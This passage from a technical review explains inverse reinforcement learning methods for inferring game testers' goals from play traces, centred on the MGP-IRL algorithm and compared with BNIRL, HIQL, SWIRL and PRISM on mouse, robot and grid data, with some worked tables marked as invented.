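### What narrows the choice

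One remedy is to assume a value for the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust explain that the behaviour then determines all the other rewards, provided that the discount and the workings of the environment are also known. They describe a 2026 study of people reading serial fiction, in which Lee and colleagues always set the reward for stopping to zero. Doing nothing could serve the same purpose in a game. If the assumed value is wrong, the other rewards will be wrong too, and the error will be hard to notice because the rewards will still fit the behaviour perfectly.

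Shehab and colleagues add assumptions about the form of the reward instead. They study people whose rewards change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because each moment may have its own reward. They first assume that the reward changes as rarely as possible, and prove that a fairly simple algorithm finds the smallest number of changes that can explain a given policy. Second, they assume that the rewards at all times are mixtures of a few shared features, which the program also has to learn.

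They tested the first assumption on a grid of five squares by five, in runs of 50 moves with five changes of reward. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found every change. Given only recorded runs, it needed a great many of them:

| Recorded runs | Average number of changes found (true number: 5) |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

With too little data, the algorithm fitted the behaviour with fewer changes than there really were. Ariyurek and colleagues had 427 traces in total, which could still have been enough, because fitting a few weights to named contacts is a much smaller problem than the one Shehab and colleagues faced. They had to estimate the probability of every action in every state at every moment, with no features to help. The table does show how heavily a method must rely on its features when data are scarce.

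The second assumption helped rewards carry over to new boards. Shehab and colleagues took rewards learned on an open grid and used them on one with added barriers and another with squares that tend to trap the agent. They measured how well the resulting policies predicted behaviour under the true reward. Scores closer to zero are better. On the grid with barriers, their method scored −1.252, against −1.250 for a policy computed from the true reward. Ordinary maximum entropy scored −1.324, even with the correct features, because it assumes that the reward never changes. These tests started from the exact policy, so they don't show how well the assumption would work with only a few recordings.

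Watching the same person in different environments can help more directly. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the effects of actions differ enough between them. In the example with the special square, a tester with the altered reward would press "up" forever on the second level. When the real tester doesn't, we can rule out the altered reward.

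Full knowledge of the reward may not be necessary. According to Rawat and Rust, Rolland and colleagues proved that a reward learned in several environments will carry over to a new one under a weaker condition, even if some ambiguity remains. This result is more useful for a test agent, which only has to behave correctly on the next level.

### A tester recorded on several levels

Ariyurek and colleagues learned a tester's goals for each level from recordings of the tester playing the other three. If the key is beside a wall on one level and far from any wall on another, comparing the recordings from those two levels can show whether the tester was after the key or the wall.

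However, the proofs about several environments don't carry over directly. They assume that the person has the same reward in every environment, while a tester may aim to strike walls on the first level and try something else on the next. They also assume that one reward must explain all the environments at once, but the MGP-IRL algorithm, as printed, takes one trace at a time. If it fits separate weights to each trace, the second level adds another set of weights without narrowing down the first.

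Ariyurek and colleagues note that the weights improve as the program processes more play, but only if testers repeat the same objective in different runs. There was little room for such repetition, since the 427 traces average about 2.4 per tester and level, or roughly seven per tester across the three levels behind each set of goals.

The program had even less to learn from for sword strokes, because the avatar can use the sword only on the first two levels of each game. When the program learns goals for level 1, all its examples of strokes come from level 2. With only that one layout, it cannot distinguish a tester who wanted to strike the wall from one who was only passing it on the way to the key.

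## Splitting a trace into goals with the MGP-IRL algorithm

The approach so far fits a single set of weights to everything a tester did in a session. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods similarly assume one reward behind all the recorded behaviour. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) describes this assumption as hard to meet in practice. It suits testers particularly badly, because they often check one thing and then move on to another.

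A single reward can account for the order in which a tester touches things only through its weights, so a tester who leaves the key for later can seem to care far less about the key than about walls.

A single reward also causes problems when an agent uses it to play. In the key-and-door game, the avatar can try the door without the key only before picking the key up, because it can't lose the key afterwards. Suppose a tester tried the locked door and then fetched the key. On a new level, the key is 2 moves from the start and the door is 12 moves away in the opposite direction. Each of the two contacts is worth 1 point, and nothing else affects the score.

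If both rewards are available from the start, an agent that goes to the door first earns 0.57 for the door and 0.29 for the key after discounting, or 0.86 in total. An agent that takes the key straight away earns 0.95. A reward-maximizing agent therefore takes the key and never tests the locked door. If the agent could earn only the door reward until it had tried the door, it would have no reason to fetch the key first.

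Ariyurek and colleagues split a trace into several ordered goals partly because of this kind of skipping. They add that agents play simple goals more easily than complex ones, and that testers order their steps for a purpose. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues sorted only whole traces by intention, which doesn't help when a tester's intention changes partway through a trace.

MGP-IRL (multiple greedy-policy inverse reinforcement learning) searches a trace for these changes. It still assumes nearly optimal play, but only within each stretch between changes. Arıyürek describes the approach as cutting the trace aggressively and then merging the pieces as long as the fit allows.

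### From pieces to goals

The algorithm takes the game, one trace and a likelihood threshold, κ_T, as input. The threshold sets how much worse the fit may become before the algorithm starts a new goal.

MGP-IRL first replays the trace and cuts it wherever the kind of contact changes (line 2 of the published algorithm). It makes a cut when either of the two objects in contact changes, or when the contact switches between moving into something and using an action on it. Changes of position or direction don't cause a cut. If a tester strikes three walls in different places and then walks into the door, the algorithm produces two pieces, one for the walls and one for the door.

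It is less clear how the algorithm treats the steps between contacts. The method counts floor squares as objects elsewhere, so each walk from one wall to the next could form its own piece. The team's worked example has no such pieces, which suggests that these steps belong to the same piece as the contact that follows them.

The program then builds a goal segment, a stretch of the trace that one test goal can explain. The segment starts out empty, and the program adds pieces to it in order:

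1. It turns the contact in the next piece into a feature, leaving the weight, direction preference and repetition limit blank (line 6).
2. It joins the piece to the current segment and adds the feature to the segment's list (lines 7 and 8).
3. It replays the joined stretch to find the repetition limits (line 9).
4. It fits new weights for all the features on the list, using MLIRL (line 10).
5. It calculates κ_b, the log likelihood of the joined stretch under these weights (line 11).
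6. It subtracts κ_b from κ_a, the log likelihood of the segment without the new piece. If the loss is at most κ_T, it keeps the joined stretch as the current segment and goes on to the next piece (lines 12 to 14).
7. If the loss is greater than κ_T, it turns the old segment into a test goal and empties the current segment. It then takes the rejected piece again as the start of a new segment (lines 15 to 18).

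When there are no pieces left, the program turns the remaining segment into the final goal (lines 19 to 21).

The repetition limits have to be set before the weights. Suppose a tester strikes a wall twice and walks away. With a limit of 2, leaving makes sense because further strikes earn no reward. Without a limit, the tester could have kept collecting the reward, so the program would have to treat leaving as a mistake or lower the weight of walls. Ariyurek and colleagues call the problem ill-posed if the agent can collect a reward an unknown number of times.

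To choose between *Each* and *All*, the program runs steps 1 to 5 twice for each piece and keeps the version with the higher likelihood. Because it varies only the newest feature, a segment with five features needs ten fits instead of the 32 needed to try every combination of preferences. But the program doesn't revisit an earlier preference if a later contact makes the other choice look better.

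Line 12 also lets the program skip the likelihood test in two cases. The program always adds the first piece of a segment, since there is nothing to compare it with. It also adds any piece that brings no new feature to the list.

This second exception can hide a change of goal. Suppose a tester strikes a few walls, tries the door and then strikes walls again, this time to look for a hidden exit. If the program has already merged the first wall strikes with the door attempt, it also adds the later strikes, however badly they fit.

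Each time the program completes a goal, it carries out that segment's actions in the game so that the next segment starts from the right board. It also clears the interaction state, so the same wall can give a reward again under a later goal.

### The walls, the door and the key

Ariyurek and colleagues explain the algorithm with the example of the tester who strikes walls on the way to the locked door and then strikes the key. They say whether the likelihood rises or falls at each step but give no numbers, so the log likelihoods below are invented to show how the threshold works.

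| Stretch | Log likelihood (invented) | Loss from the new piece | κ_T = 0 | κ_T = 0.5 | κ_T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | −0.40 | None | Start | Start | Start |
| Walls and door | −0.35 | −0.05 | Merge | Merge | Merge |
| Walls, door and key | −0.80 | 0.45 | Cut | Merge | Merge |

Adding the door improves the fit because the tester was walking towards it while striking the walls, so a reward for the door helps explain the steps between strikes. The loss is negative, and the program merges the two pieces at all three thresholds.

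Adding a reward for the key makes the fit worse. The tester could have hit the key much earlier, so the reward makes it harder to explain why the tester made other moves first. The log likelihood falls from −0.35 to −0.80, a loss of 0.45.

With a threshold of 0, the program produces two goals. The agent has to strike walls and try the door before it gets a reward for striking the key. At 0.5 or 1.0, all three contacts belong to one goal, and the agent can make them in whatever order earns the most reward on the new level.

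With a threshold of 0, the program can add a new kind of contact only if the joined stretch fits at least as well as before. Higher thresholds produce fewer, larger goals. If the threshold is high enough, the program never cuts the trace, and the result is a single MLIRL fit to the whole session.

### How much the agent has to test

The weights in a goal give the agent a reason to strike walls, but they don't specify how many walls are enough. This is the job of the criterion, a percentage attached to each feature. In Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer (2020), in *Enhancing the Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for Video Game Testing*, a test goal is a set of features with a criterion for each one:

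h = {φ₀, …, φₙ, c₀, …, cₙ}

For a human-like agent, the program calculates the criterion from the tester's own segment:

criterion = (objects tried ÷ objects of that kind on the level) × 100

The example board has 27 walls and one door. If the tester struck 9 walls and tried the door, the criterion is 33% for walls and 100% for the door. On a level with 40 walls, 33% means striking about 13 of them.

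A goal defined by a percentage is more flexible than one defined by an exact state. There are about 4.7 million ways to choose 9 walls out of 27, and each leaves a different interaction state, but all of them should count as completing the goal. Some earlier methods for splitting traces, including the one by Šošić and colleagues, define a subgoal as a particular state. Ariyurek and colleagues object that such goals are hard to use on other levels.

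Criteria also distinguish goals that would otherwise look the same. The goals of a tester who strikes one wall and a tester who strikes them all may both have a single feature for striking walls, with the same weight and repetition limit, and differ only in their criterion.

But using a percentage assumes that testers think in proportions. A tester who strikes 9 of 27 walls may have wanted to test a third of them, thought nine was enough, or picked a few from each side of the room. These aims would lead to different numbers of strikes on the larger level.

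The assumption is more noticeable for rare objects. A tester who tries the only door on a level has tried 100% of the doors, so an agent on a level with three doors has to try all three.

The formula also counts objects that nobody can reach, such as the four corner squares of a walled rectangular board, which touch only other walls. If the next level contains thick blocks of wall, 33% of all its walls could be nearly as many as can be reached, or more.

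The agent works through the goals in the tester's order. Once it meets the criterion for a feature, further contacts of that kind earn a smaller reward, which encourages it to finish the rest of the goal. After meeting enough of the current goal's criteria, it moves to the next one.

### How many goals the program found

Ariyurek and colleagues ran MGP-IRL on the testers' traces with thresholds of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. They propose using 0, partly because of how well the resulting agents found bugs and behaved like testers.

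In Game A, the program split the traces most often at a threshold of 0 and least often at 1.0, where it usually kept the whole trace as one goal. Game B has a larger board and an extra puzzle, in which the avatar must push a water bucket into a fire. A threshold of 0 again produced the most splits and 1.0 the fewest. Game C had more splits than the other games at every threshold.

The team published these counts in a chart without exact figures. The chart's scale runs to 70 splits per trace, so some goal sequences may be long.

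Part of the increase in Game C may come from its longer sessions. In Arıyürek's thesis, the 95% confidence interval for the average trace length is 75 to 100 actions in Game C, compared with 41 to 59 in Game A and 39 to 50 in Game B. A longer trace gives the program more places to cut, even if the tester changes goals no more often per move.

The team is inconsistent about the highest threshold, 1.0. They write in their discussion that the program used whole traces at this threshold in all three games. But if the number of splits rose in Game C at every threshold, the program must have cut some traces at 1.0 as well. The claim is probably a simplification of the result for Game A.

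Splitting a trace into more goals makes the exact weights less important. If striking the key is the only contact in a goal, its weight doesn't have to be compared with the weight for walls. It only has to be high enough to make the trip worthwhile after the fixed penalties and small exploration rewards along the way. The order of the goals and their criteria now capture much of what a single reward would have to express through weights, so the ambiguity of the weights should be less of a problem.

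The disadvantage is that the program has less evidence for each goal. If a trace of 50 actions contains ten goals, the program learns each one from an average of five actions, so a single odd move can have a large effect.

The split counts also can't show whether the program cut the traces in the right places. To check that, the team would have needed a record of when the testers switched goals.

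### A sum or an average

The three thresholds are hard to interpret because Ariyurek and colleagues don't say whether the program adds up the log probabilities of all the actions in a stretch or averages them. They note only that MLIRL uses log likelihoods, and Arıyürek repeats this in the thesis without specifying which calculation is used.

Using the sum or the average can change where the program cuts. No action has a log probability above zero, so the sum usually falls as a stretch gets longer, even when the fit is good. Suppose the fitted reward gives each of the tester's moves a probability of 90%. Ten more such moves lower the sum by about 1.05, enough for a cut even at a threshold of 1.0, but leave the average at about −0.11.

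In the example with the walls and the door, if the invented values of −0.40 and −0.35 are averages over 10 moves for the walls alone and 16 moves for the walls and door together, the corresponding sums are −4.0 and −5.6. The program merges the pieces at every threshold if it compares averages, because the fit improves, but cuts at every threshold if it compares sums, because the fit worsens by 1.6.

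The log likelihood in MGP-IRL appears to be a sum, because Ariyurek and colleagues take it from Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, whose formula adds the log probabilities of all the actions. In one of that team's examples, MLIRL learned from a single path across a five-by-five grid. The fitted reward gave the path a likelihood of 0.1662, which is a log likelihood of about −1.8. By that measure, even a short path that the reward explains well goes past the highest threshold.

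The split counts fit an average better than a sum. At a threshold of 1.0, the program kept most of the Game A traces whole, although they were around 50 actions long. This could also happen with sums if the traces consisted of many short pieces, since the program tests the loss from each piece separately. But every new piece would need to have a loss below 1.0, which seems unlikely for testers who kept changing what they did.

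If scores are averaged per action, we would expect traces to stay whole. On a level without the sword, the tester has five possible actions, and a model that picks at random scores about −1.6 per action. A fitted reward should do at least that well, because setting all the weights to zero already makes every action equally likely. The average can therefore fall by more than 1.0 only if an excellent fit becomes almost as bad as guessing.

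This makes an average more likely, but the published descriptions don't confirm it. The difference matters to anyone repeating the experiment, because an average loss of 0.5 per action over a stretch of 50 actions is a summed loss of about 25.

### Cuts that the program never revisits

Whichever likelihood it uses, MGP-IRL decides on each merge before processing the rest of the trace, and it never moves or removes a cut afterwards. This greedy search takes the best option at each step, so it can miss a better overall solution.

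This could go wrong in Game B. For example, a tester might strike some walls, push the water bucket a few squares and then push it into the fire. The pushes belong together because the tester made them all to put out the fire. But the bucket stands near the last wall, so the first push also fits reasonably well with the wall strikes. The average log likelihoods in the table below are again invented, and the threshold is 0.

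| Stretch the program considers | Average log likelihood (invented) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Walls | −0.40 | Start |
| Walls and bucket | −0.38 | Merge |
| Walls, bucket and fire | −0.60 | Cut before the fire |

The program produces one goal for the walls and the bucket, and another for the fire. It never evaluates the bucket and the fire together as a single goal, even if that stretch would have scored −0.10.

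This mistake could ruin the test on another level. Under the first goal, the agent gets a reward for pushing the bucket in any direction. If it pushes the bucket into a corner, it can't get the bucket out again, so it can't reach the goal of bringing water to the fire.

Higher thresholds also let small losses add up. After every merge, the program replaces κ_a with the likelihood of the new, longer segment and measures the next loss from there. With a threshold of 0.5, the likelihood could fall from −0.2 to −0.6, then to −1.0 and −1.4. Each drop is only 0.4, so the program makes no cut, even though the total drop is 1.2.

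With a threshold of 0, losses can't build up in this way, except through pieces that add no new feature, but even a tiny loss causes a cut. MLIRL starts from random weights and appears to stop after 20 rounds in this study, so a small difference between two likelihoods may only mean that one fit was less complete. Two runs on the same trace could therefore produce different goals.

An accidental contact can also become a goal. If a tester bumps into a wall on the way to the key, the program creates a feature for the bump, as it would for any other contact, and starts a new segment if the bump makes the fit worse. Ariyurek and colleagues list making MGP-IRL more robust to random actions as future work.

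They suggest two ways to improve the splitting itself. The first is dynamic programming, a method that finds the best overall solution by building on the best solutions to smaller parts of the problem. They don't work out the details, but a standard version would use a rule like this:

F(j) = max over i < j of [F(i) + L(i + 1, j) − c]

Here F(j) is the best score for the first j pieces of the trace, with F(0) = 0. L(i + 1, j) is the summed log likelihood of pieces i + 1 to j when a single goal covers them, and c is a fixed penalty for each goal. The program would try every starting point for the last goal and add the best score for the pieces before it. In the Game B example, it would compare treating the bucket and fire as one goal with every other way of dividing the trace.

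The penalty c has a similar purpose to κ_T. Without it, the program would usually split the trace into many tiny goals, because each goal gets its own weights. Someone would still have to choose the value of c.

The rule works because a stretch's score doesn't depend on earlier cuts. The trace determines what the board looks like at the start of the stretch, and the interaction state always starts empty.

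Ariyurek and colleagues warn that dynamic programming would take longer. The greedy search fits each piece once, and once more if it has to start a new segment with it, so a trace with n pieces requires at most 2n − 1 stretches. Dynamic programming has to fit every possible stretch, which makes n(n + 1)/2:

| Pieces in the trace | Stretches for the greedy search (at most) | Stretches for dynamic programming |
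|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 55 |
| 50 | 99 | 1,275 |

At an estimated 40 solves per stretch, a trace with 50 pieces requires solving the game 51,000 times, compared with at most 3,960 for the greedy search. The longest stretches also have the most features, which makes them slower to solve. Limiting the length of a goal would reduce the work but rule out some possible ways to split the trace.

Even then, the program could only cut the trace where the kind of contact changes. If a tester struck five walls to check that they were solid and then another five to look for a secret passage, the program would put all ten strikes in one piece.

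The second suggestion avoids the search by asking testers to divide their own traces. MGP-IRL would then only have to find the repetition limits, direction preferences and weights for each part. This would take less computing time, and a tester could mark a change of purpose that the contacts don't show.

However, it would take more of the testers' time, and they might not remember exactly why they did something. Ariyurek and colleagues also point out that it would work for in-house testing but not for an open beta, where a studio can collect far more play traces from the public.

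A studio could combine the two kinds of data by asking a few in-house testers to mark their goals and using the program to split the beta traces. The studio could also choose κ_T by comparing the program's cuts in the marked traces with the testers' own.

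## Other models of when a person changes goals

MGP-IRL looks for the points in a trace where a tester changed goals, but it has no model of when people tend to do so. Other researchers have built such models, mostly from recordings of mice and robots. Some of their methods are less affected by stray actions and can correct their own early mistakes.

The simplest way to allow for several goals is to sort whole traces by goal. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' program starts with rough guesses at several reward functions. It then repeatedly estimates how likely each trace is to come from each function and refits the functions to the traces, weighted by those estimates. Several later methods also use this procedure, called expectation-maximisation (EM).

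Sorting traces by goal works if one tester strikes walls all session and another tries doors. If both testers start with the walls and then move on to the doors, their traces look alike, and the program fits a single reward function that covers both walls and doors.

### Subgoals as places

Michini and How's Bayesian nonparametric inverse reinforcement learning (BNIRL), published in 2012, divides a trace into subgoals. Each subgoal is a single state g that carries a reward C:

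R_g(s) = C if s = g, and 0 otherwise

The program labels every move in the trace with the subgoal that the person was heading for. Nobody has to say in advance how many subgoals there are. Instead, the labels follow a Chinese restaurant process, named after diners who tend to join the fuller tables:

P(the move belongs to subgoal j) ∝ n_j for a subgoal already in use, or α for a new one

Here n_j is the number of other moves with label j, and a larger α makes new subgoals more likely. The program multiplies this probability by how well the subgoal explains the move, which it calculates with a softmax rule like the one in MLIRL.

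Suppose a trace has ten moves. The program has labelled six of them "door" and three "key", and α is 1. On the remaining move, the tester steps towards the key. The probabilities of that step are invented:

| Subgoal | Share from the counts | Probability of the step | Product | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 21% |
| Key | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 72% |
| A new one | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 7% |

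The program draws a label for a move at random in these proportions, then does the same for another move. It passes through the trace many times, so it can revise an early label based on later ones, which MGP-IRL's greedy search can't do.

However, the counts ignore order. Six door moves in a row have the same effect as six scattered through the trace, so BNIRL has trouble distinguishing a slip from a real change of goal.

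Šošić and colleagues found a worse problem in BNIRL's predictions for states the person never visited. The probability of each subgoal there depends only on the counts. If the program labels the tenth move "key", the door has six moves and the key has four, with α still 1. In every new state, even one right beside the key, the model then predicts a probability of 6/11, or 55%, that the tester is heading for the door.

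Their repair makes the labels depend on distance. The program links each state i either to another state j or to itself:

P(i links to j) ∝ f(d_ij) if j is another state, or ν if j is i itself

The function f shrinks as the distance d_ij grows. This distance is the expected number of moves to get from i to j, so two squares on opposite sides of a long wall can be far apart. States joined by a chain of links share a subgoal. A new square beside the key will probably link to squares from which the person went to the key.

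A second version links moves that are close together in time. This suits testers better, because the first version gives each state only one subgoal, and a tester can have different subgoals in the same state. For example, a tester without the key may cross a square on the way to the locked door, then cross it again on the way to the key, with nothing changed on the board.

Šošić and colleagues tested the time-based version on eight sets of movements recorded by guiding a robot arm by hand. They reduced the recordings to five positions per second on a grid of 1-centimetre squares and marked the true subgoals themselves. They then measured the distance between the inferred and marked subgoals at each moment. The median error was about the width of a grid square in most sets, and on average it was more than 70% lower than BNIRL's.

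Both methods made larger errors around goal changes. Šošić and colleagues attribute this partly to their own markings, which were somewhat subjective at those points. A studio that asked testers to mark their goals would probably have the same problem.

Even after the repair, a subgoal is a location on one map. In the key-and-door game, BNIRL can express "go to the key" only as something like "go to square ⟨4, 2⟩". If the designer moves the key, the agent still heads for the old square, which may now be a wall. Ariyurek and colleagues say they developed MGP-IRL because BNIRL doesn't generalise to unseen states and the repaired method finds subgoals only within the same level. MGP-IRL instead defines goals as kinds of contact.

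The labelling process doesn't require subgoals to be places. Šošić and colleagues note that a subgoal could have any reward function, but they use single states to keep the computation manageable. If subgoals are places, the program can solve the game once for each place before labelling and reuse the answers. It couldn't do this for weighted contacts, which can have infinitely many combinations of weights.

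Maske, Kieson and colleagues (2016), in *Can Co-robots Learn to Teach?*, used a procedure that looks more like MGP-IRL. They recorded experts loading a truck with a scale-model excavator and cut the recordings wherever a joint started, stopped or reversed. This produced 14 kinds of movement. Their program then grouped the pieces by distance, starting a new group whenever a piece was farther than a threshold λ from the centre of every existing group. Like κ_T in MGP-IRL, λ controls the number of goals, but λ applies to distance and κ_T to loss of fit.

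### Goals that follow a Markov chain

People usually stay with a goal for a while. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) builds this tendency into hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL). The researcher chooses the number of goals, K, and each goal has its own reward function. At every step, the person keeps the current goal or switches to another with fixed probabilities, so the sequence of goals is a Markov chain.

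Such a chain makes the method less sensitive to stray actions. Suppose there are two goals, and a tester has a 95% chance of keeping the current one at each move, so a goal lasts 20 moves on average. To treat one accidental bump as a separate goal, the program has to assume that the tester switched goals and then switched back. That has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, compared with 0.95 × 0.95 for keeping the same goal both times, so the bump would have to be 361 times as probable under the other goal to make up the difference. By contrast, MGP-IRL with a threshold of 0 may start a new goal after even a tiny loss of fit.

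HIQL learns the chain and the rewards together by EM:

1. It passes forwards and backwards through each trace to estimate the probability of each goal at each move, using the moves on both sides. This is the Baum–Welch algorithm.
2. It sets the probability of switching from goal i to goal j to the expected number of such switches divided by the expected number of moves spent on goal i.
3. It refits each reward function, with every move weighted by the probability that it belongs to that goal.

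In the third step, HIQL solves a set of linear equations to calculate a separate reward for each action in each state, which is much faster than the repeated solving in MLIRL.

All traces share the same K reward functions. If a mouse looks for water in a hundred traces, the program learns the reward for water from all of them. MGP-IRL, by contrast, fits each segment separately.

Zhu and colleagues tried HIQL on mice moving freely in a dark maze with 127 nodes and water at one of them. They used 200 traces from thirsty mice and 207 from mice that had enough water. The researchers settled on two goals for the thirsty mice, going to the water and returning to the entrance. The water goal was more common early in the traces, and the return was more common later. HIQL predicted held-out traces better than an earlier method in which the reward drifts smoothly, which suggests that the mice changed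 goals in distinct steps. MGP-IRL also assumes that testers change goals in distinct steps.

The chain is limited because its next goal depends only on the current one. A tester who has struck nine walls is probably more likely to move on than one who has struck two, but the chain gives both the same 5% chance. MGP-IRL uses the criterion to handle this.

### Adding a short memory

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes two changes to the Markov chain. In its method, SWIRL, the chance of switching goals also depends on where the animal is, and the reward can depend on the last L states. A mouse that has just reached the water can therefore become more likely to look for something else.

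The second change matters because the maze supplied water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse had little reason to stay after drinking. In the goal that Ke and colleagues call "explore", the reward on their scale was 1.0 for leaving the water port, 0.7 for arriving there from elsewhere, and 0.4 for staying.

A wall loses its value in much the same way once a tester has hit it. But SWIRL with L = 2 tracks only the current and previous locations. The interaction state in MGP-IRL keeps a record of the wall until the program finishes the current goal, however far the avatar walks.

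In a simulation with known rewards, SWIRL recovered them accurately only with both changes. Ke and colleagues then divided the recordings of ten thirsty mice into 238 traces of 500 steps each. They tried two to five goals and judged that three fit best: water, home and exploring. Visits to the water port usually came near the end of a water segment, as expected if the segments were right. The simpler versions switched goals more often and produced some water segments with no visit to the port.

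Giving SWIRL a longer memory had mixed results. Remembering three or four states improved its predictions of the maze data but hardly changed the segments. In a separate data set of mice wandering an empty arena, remembering even two states made its predictions worse than remembering one. Ke and colleagues suspect this was because they had merged repeats of the same behaviour when preparing the data, which made the time between steps vary.

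Remembering past states also takes a lot of computation in this design, because the program treats every sequence of L states as a separate state. For the maze, remembering two states produces 127², or 16,129, combinations, and remembering three produces about 2 million.

### PRISM and longer histories

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace the chain and the fixed memory with a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the trace from one step to the next. At each step i, the network gives every goal k a share, f(φ_i)_k, where φ_i is its input at that step. The method, PRISM, then updates the shares according to how well each goal explains the action:

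P(z_i = k) = f(φ_i)_k π_k(a_i | s_i) / Σ_j f(φ_i)_j π_j(a_i | s_i)

Here z_i is the goal at step i, and π_k(a_i | s_i) is the softmax probability of the action under the reward for goal k.

This calculation is like the one in the BNIRL table, except that the first factor comes from the network instead of from counts. If the tester has just tried the locked door, a trained network might give the key a share of 80% and the door 20%. The same step towards the key would then raise the key's share to 97%.

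PRISM next trains the network to predict the updated shares and refits each reward function, using those shares to weight the moves. It repeats these steps until the results stabilize. The researcher can add penalties that discourage rapid switching, as Sheng and colleagues did for the maze. Their network has only about 50,000 parameters, and training on the maze data took about five minutes on a laptop's graphics processor.

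The first test of PRISM was a simulation where memory should help. An agent on a five-by-five grid heads for the far corner but may give up and return to the start. In an earlier version by Zhu and colleagues, each collision with a barrier gave the agent a 30% chance of changing its goal. In the new version, a hidden "frustration" counter rises by one with each collision and resets to zero when the goal changes. The chance of changing goals is 15% times the count, up to 90%. A Markov chain can't represent this, because the chance depends on how many collisions have happened since the last change.

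PRISM had the best held-out predictions in 1,024 simulated traces, with HIQL close behind. In the example that Sheng and colleagues show, its estimate that the agent had given up rose with the hidden counter. They also measured how far the learned behaviour fell short of the agent's own under the true rewards, where lower is better:

| Method | Error when heading for the corner | Error when giving up |
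|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
| HIQL | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| One fixed reward, fitted by the same linear equations | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |

Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error for both goals, but in their figures a single fixed reward had lower error for the corner. PRISM's lead over HIQL is well within the variation between test runs for the corner and only slightly exceeds it for giving up. So even in a task designed around memory, the longer history improved the recovered rewards only modestly.

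On the 238 mouse traces, PRISM found the same three goals as SWIRL and had a better held-out log likelihood (−0.65 against −0.73). If these are averages per step, PRISM gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of 52%, compared with 48% for SWIRL. Guessing at random among the four actions would give 25%.

Some of PRISM's lead over SWIRL may come from extra information. In the grid and maze experiments, its network's input at each step includes the action that the goals are supposed to explain. If the test score uses the same input, the network can choose a goal to fit an action it has already been given. In an extreme case, four goals could each stand for one of the four actions, and the score would be almost perfect without revealing anything about what the mouse wanted. The three goals that PRISM found are much more sensible than that.

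The last test used BridgeData V2, which contains recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. Sheng and colleagues grouped the camera images into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions. With four goals and no labels, PRISM split the recordings into segments of approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making minor adjustments.

PRISM requires a finite list of states and a known or estimated model of how actions change them. The model is easy to obtain in GVG-AI, where a program can run the game to see what each action does. The list of states is harder to provide, because the interaction state changes with almost every new contact and PRISM learns a separate reward for each action in each state.

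### How many goals did the person have?

HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM all need a number of goals before they start. One might hope to find it by trying several numbers and keeping the one that best predicts held-out traces. Sheng and colleagues' results show why this doesn't settle the matter:

| Number of goals | Held-out log likelihood, mice | Held-out log likelihood, robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | −2.522 |
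| 2 | −0.760 | −1.813 |
| 3 | −0.646 | −1.430 |
| 4 | −0.587 | −1.166 |
| 5 | −0.546 | −0.969 |
| 6 | −0.521 | −0.824 |

The predictions improve with every added goal, but for the mice the gains get smaller from four goals onwards, which Sheng and colleagues describe as a plateau. They chose three goals for the mice because the maze has two obvious events, drinking and going home, and because SWIRL also used three. For the robot, they stopped at four because further goals covered only brief adjustments of the gripper.

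Testing on held-out data normally reveals whether a model has learned the quirks of its training data. It may not rule out superfluous goals here, because the extra goals could capture patterns that recur in the held-out data but aren't separate purposes. For example, splitting "go to the water" into one goal for each half of the maze could improve the predictions even if the mouse only ever wanted water. The network also receives the current action as input, which may add to the effect, since more goals give it more ways to match that action.

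Zhu and colleagues use a stricter measure, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = p ln n − 2L

Here p is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations and L is the log likelihood. The model with the lowest BIC is preferred, so a new goal has to improve the fit enough to offset the penalty for its extra parameters. In the maze, the model with two goals had the lowest BIC. In another experiment, where mice had to work out which of two spouts gave water, BIC supported either two or three goals.

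Zhu and colleagues chose three goals because the result made more biological sense. The mice picked the correct spout 86% of the time under the first goal, 64% under the second and 56% under the third. The second goal looked like a loss of interest, and the third looked like deliberate exploration after the water had moved.

Sheng and colleagues chose three goals for the maze, but a rough BIC calculation from the published training scores favours five. The calculation counts 508 rewards (four actions at 127 nodes) and about 129 network parameters for each extra goal in PRISM. The same maze experiment yields two, three or five goals, depending on the model and the rule for choosing the number. Part of the difference may come from the data, since Zhu and colleagues used much shorter extracts.

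BNIRL does not fix the number of subgoals in advance, but its α still influences how many appear. In MGP-IRL, κ_T has the same influence. Zhu and colleagues note that models like BNIRL often create redundant goals and switch rapidly among them. Too few goals can let a test agent skip the locked door, while too many can make it follow the tester's exact order of contacts.

The algorithm by Shehab and colleagues finds the fewest changes of reward. It starts at the last moment and extends a stretch backwards until no single reward can explain all of it, then begins another. This resembles MGP-IRL's greedy search, but here making each stretch as long as possible never adds a change, because a reward that explains a stretch exactly also explains every part of it.

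This guarantee doesn't hold for MGP-IRL because it accepts imperfect fits, and a stretch that fits well on average can still contain a part that fits badly. Shehab and colleagues' algorithm also needs the person's full policy, which can't be recovered from a single play trace.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What a goal is | What sets the number of goals | What a change of goal can depend on | Whether goals carry over to another map |
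|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babeş-Vroman and colleagues | A reward function for a whole trace | The researcher | Nothing, as goals don't change within a trace | Yes, if the features don't name places |
| BNIRL | One rewarded state | α and the data | No memory of earlier moves | No |
| Šošić and colleagues' repair | One rewarded state | ν, the distance function and the data | Nearness in space or time | Only to unvisited states on the same map |
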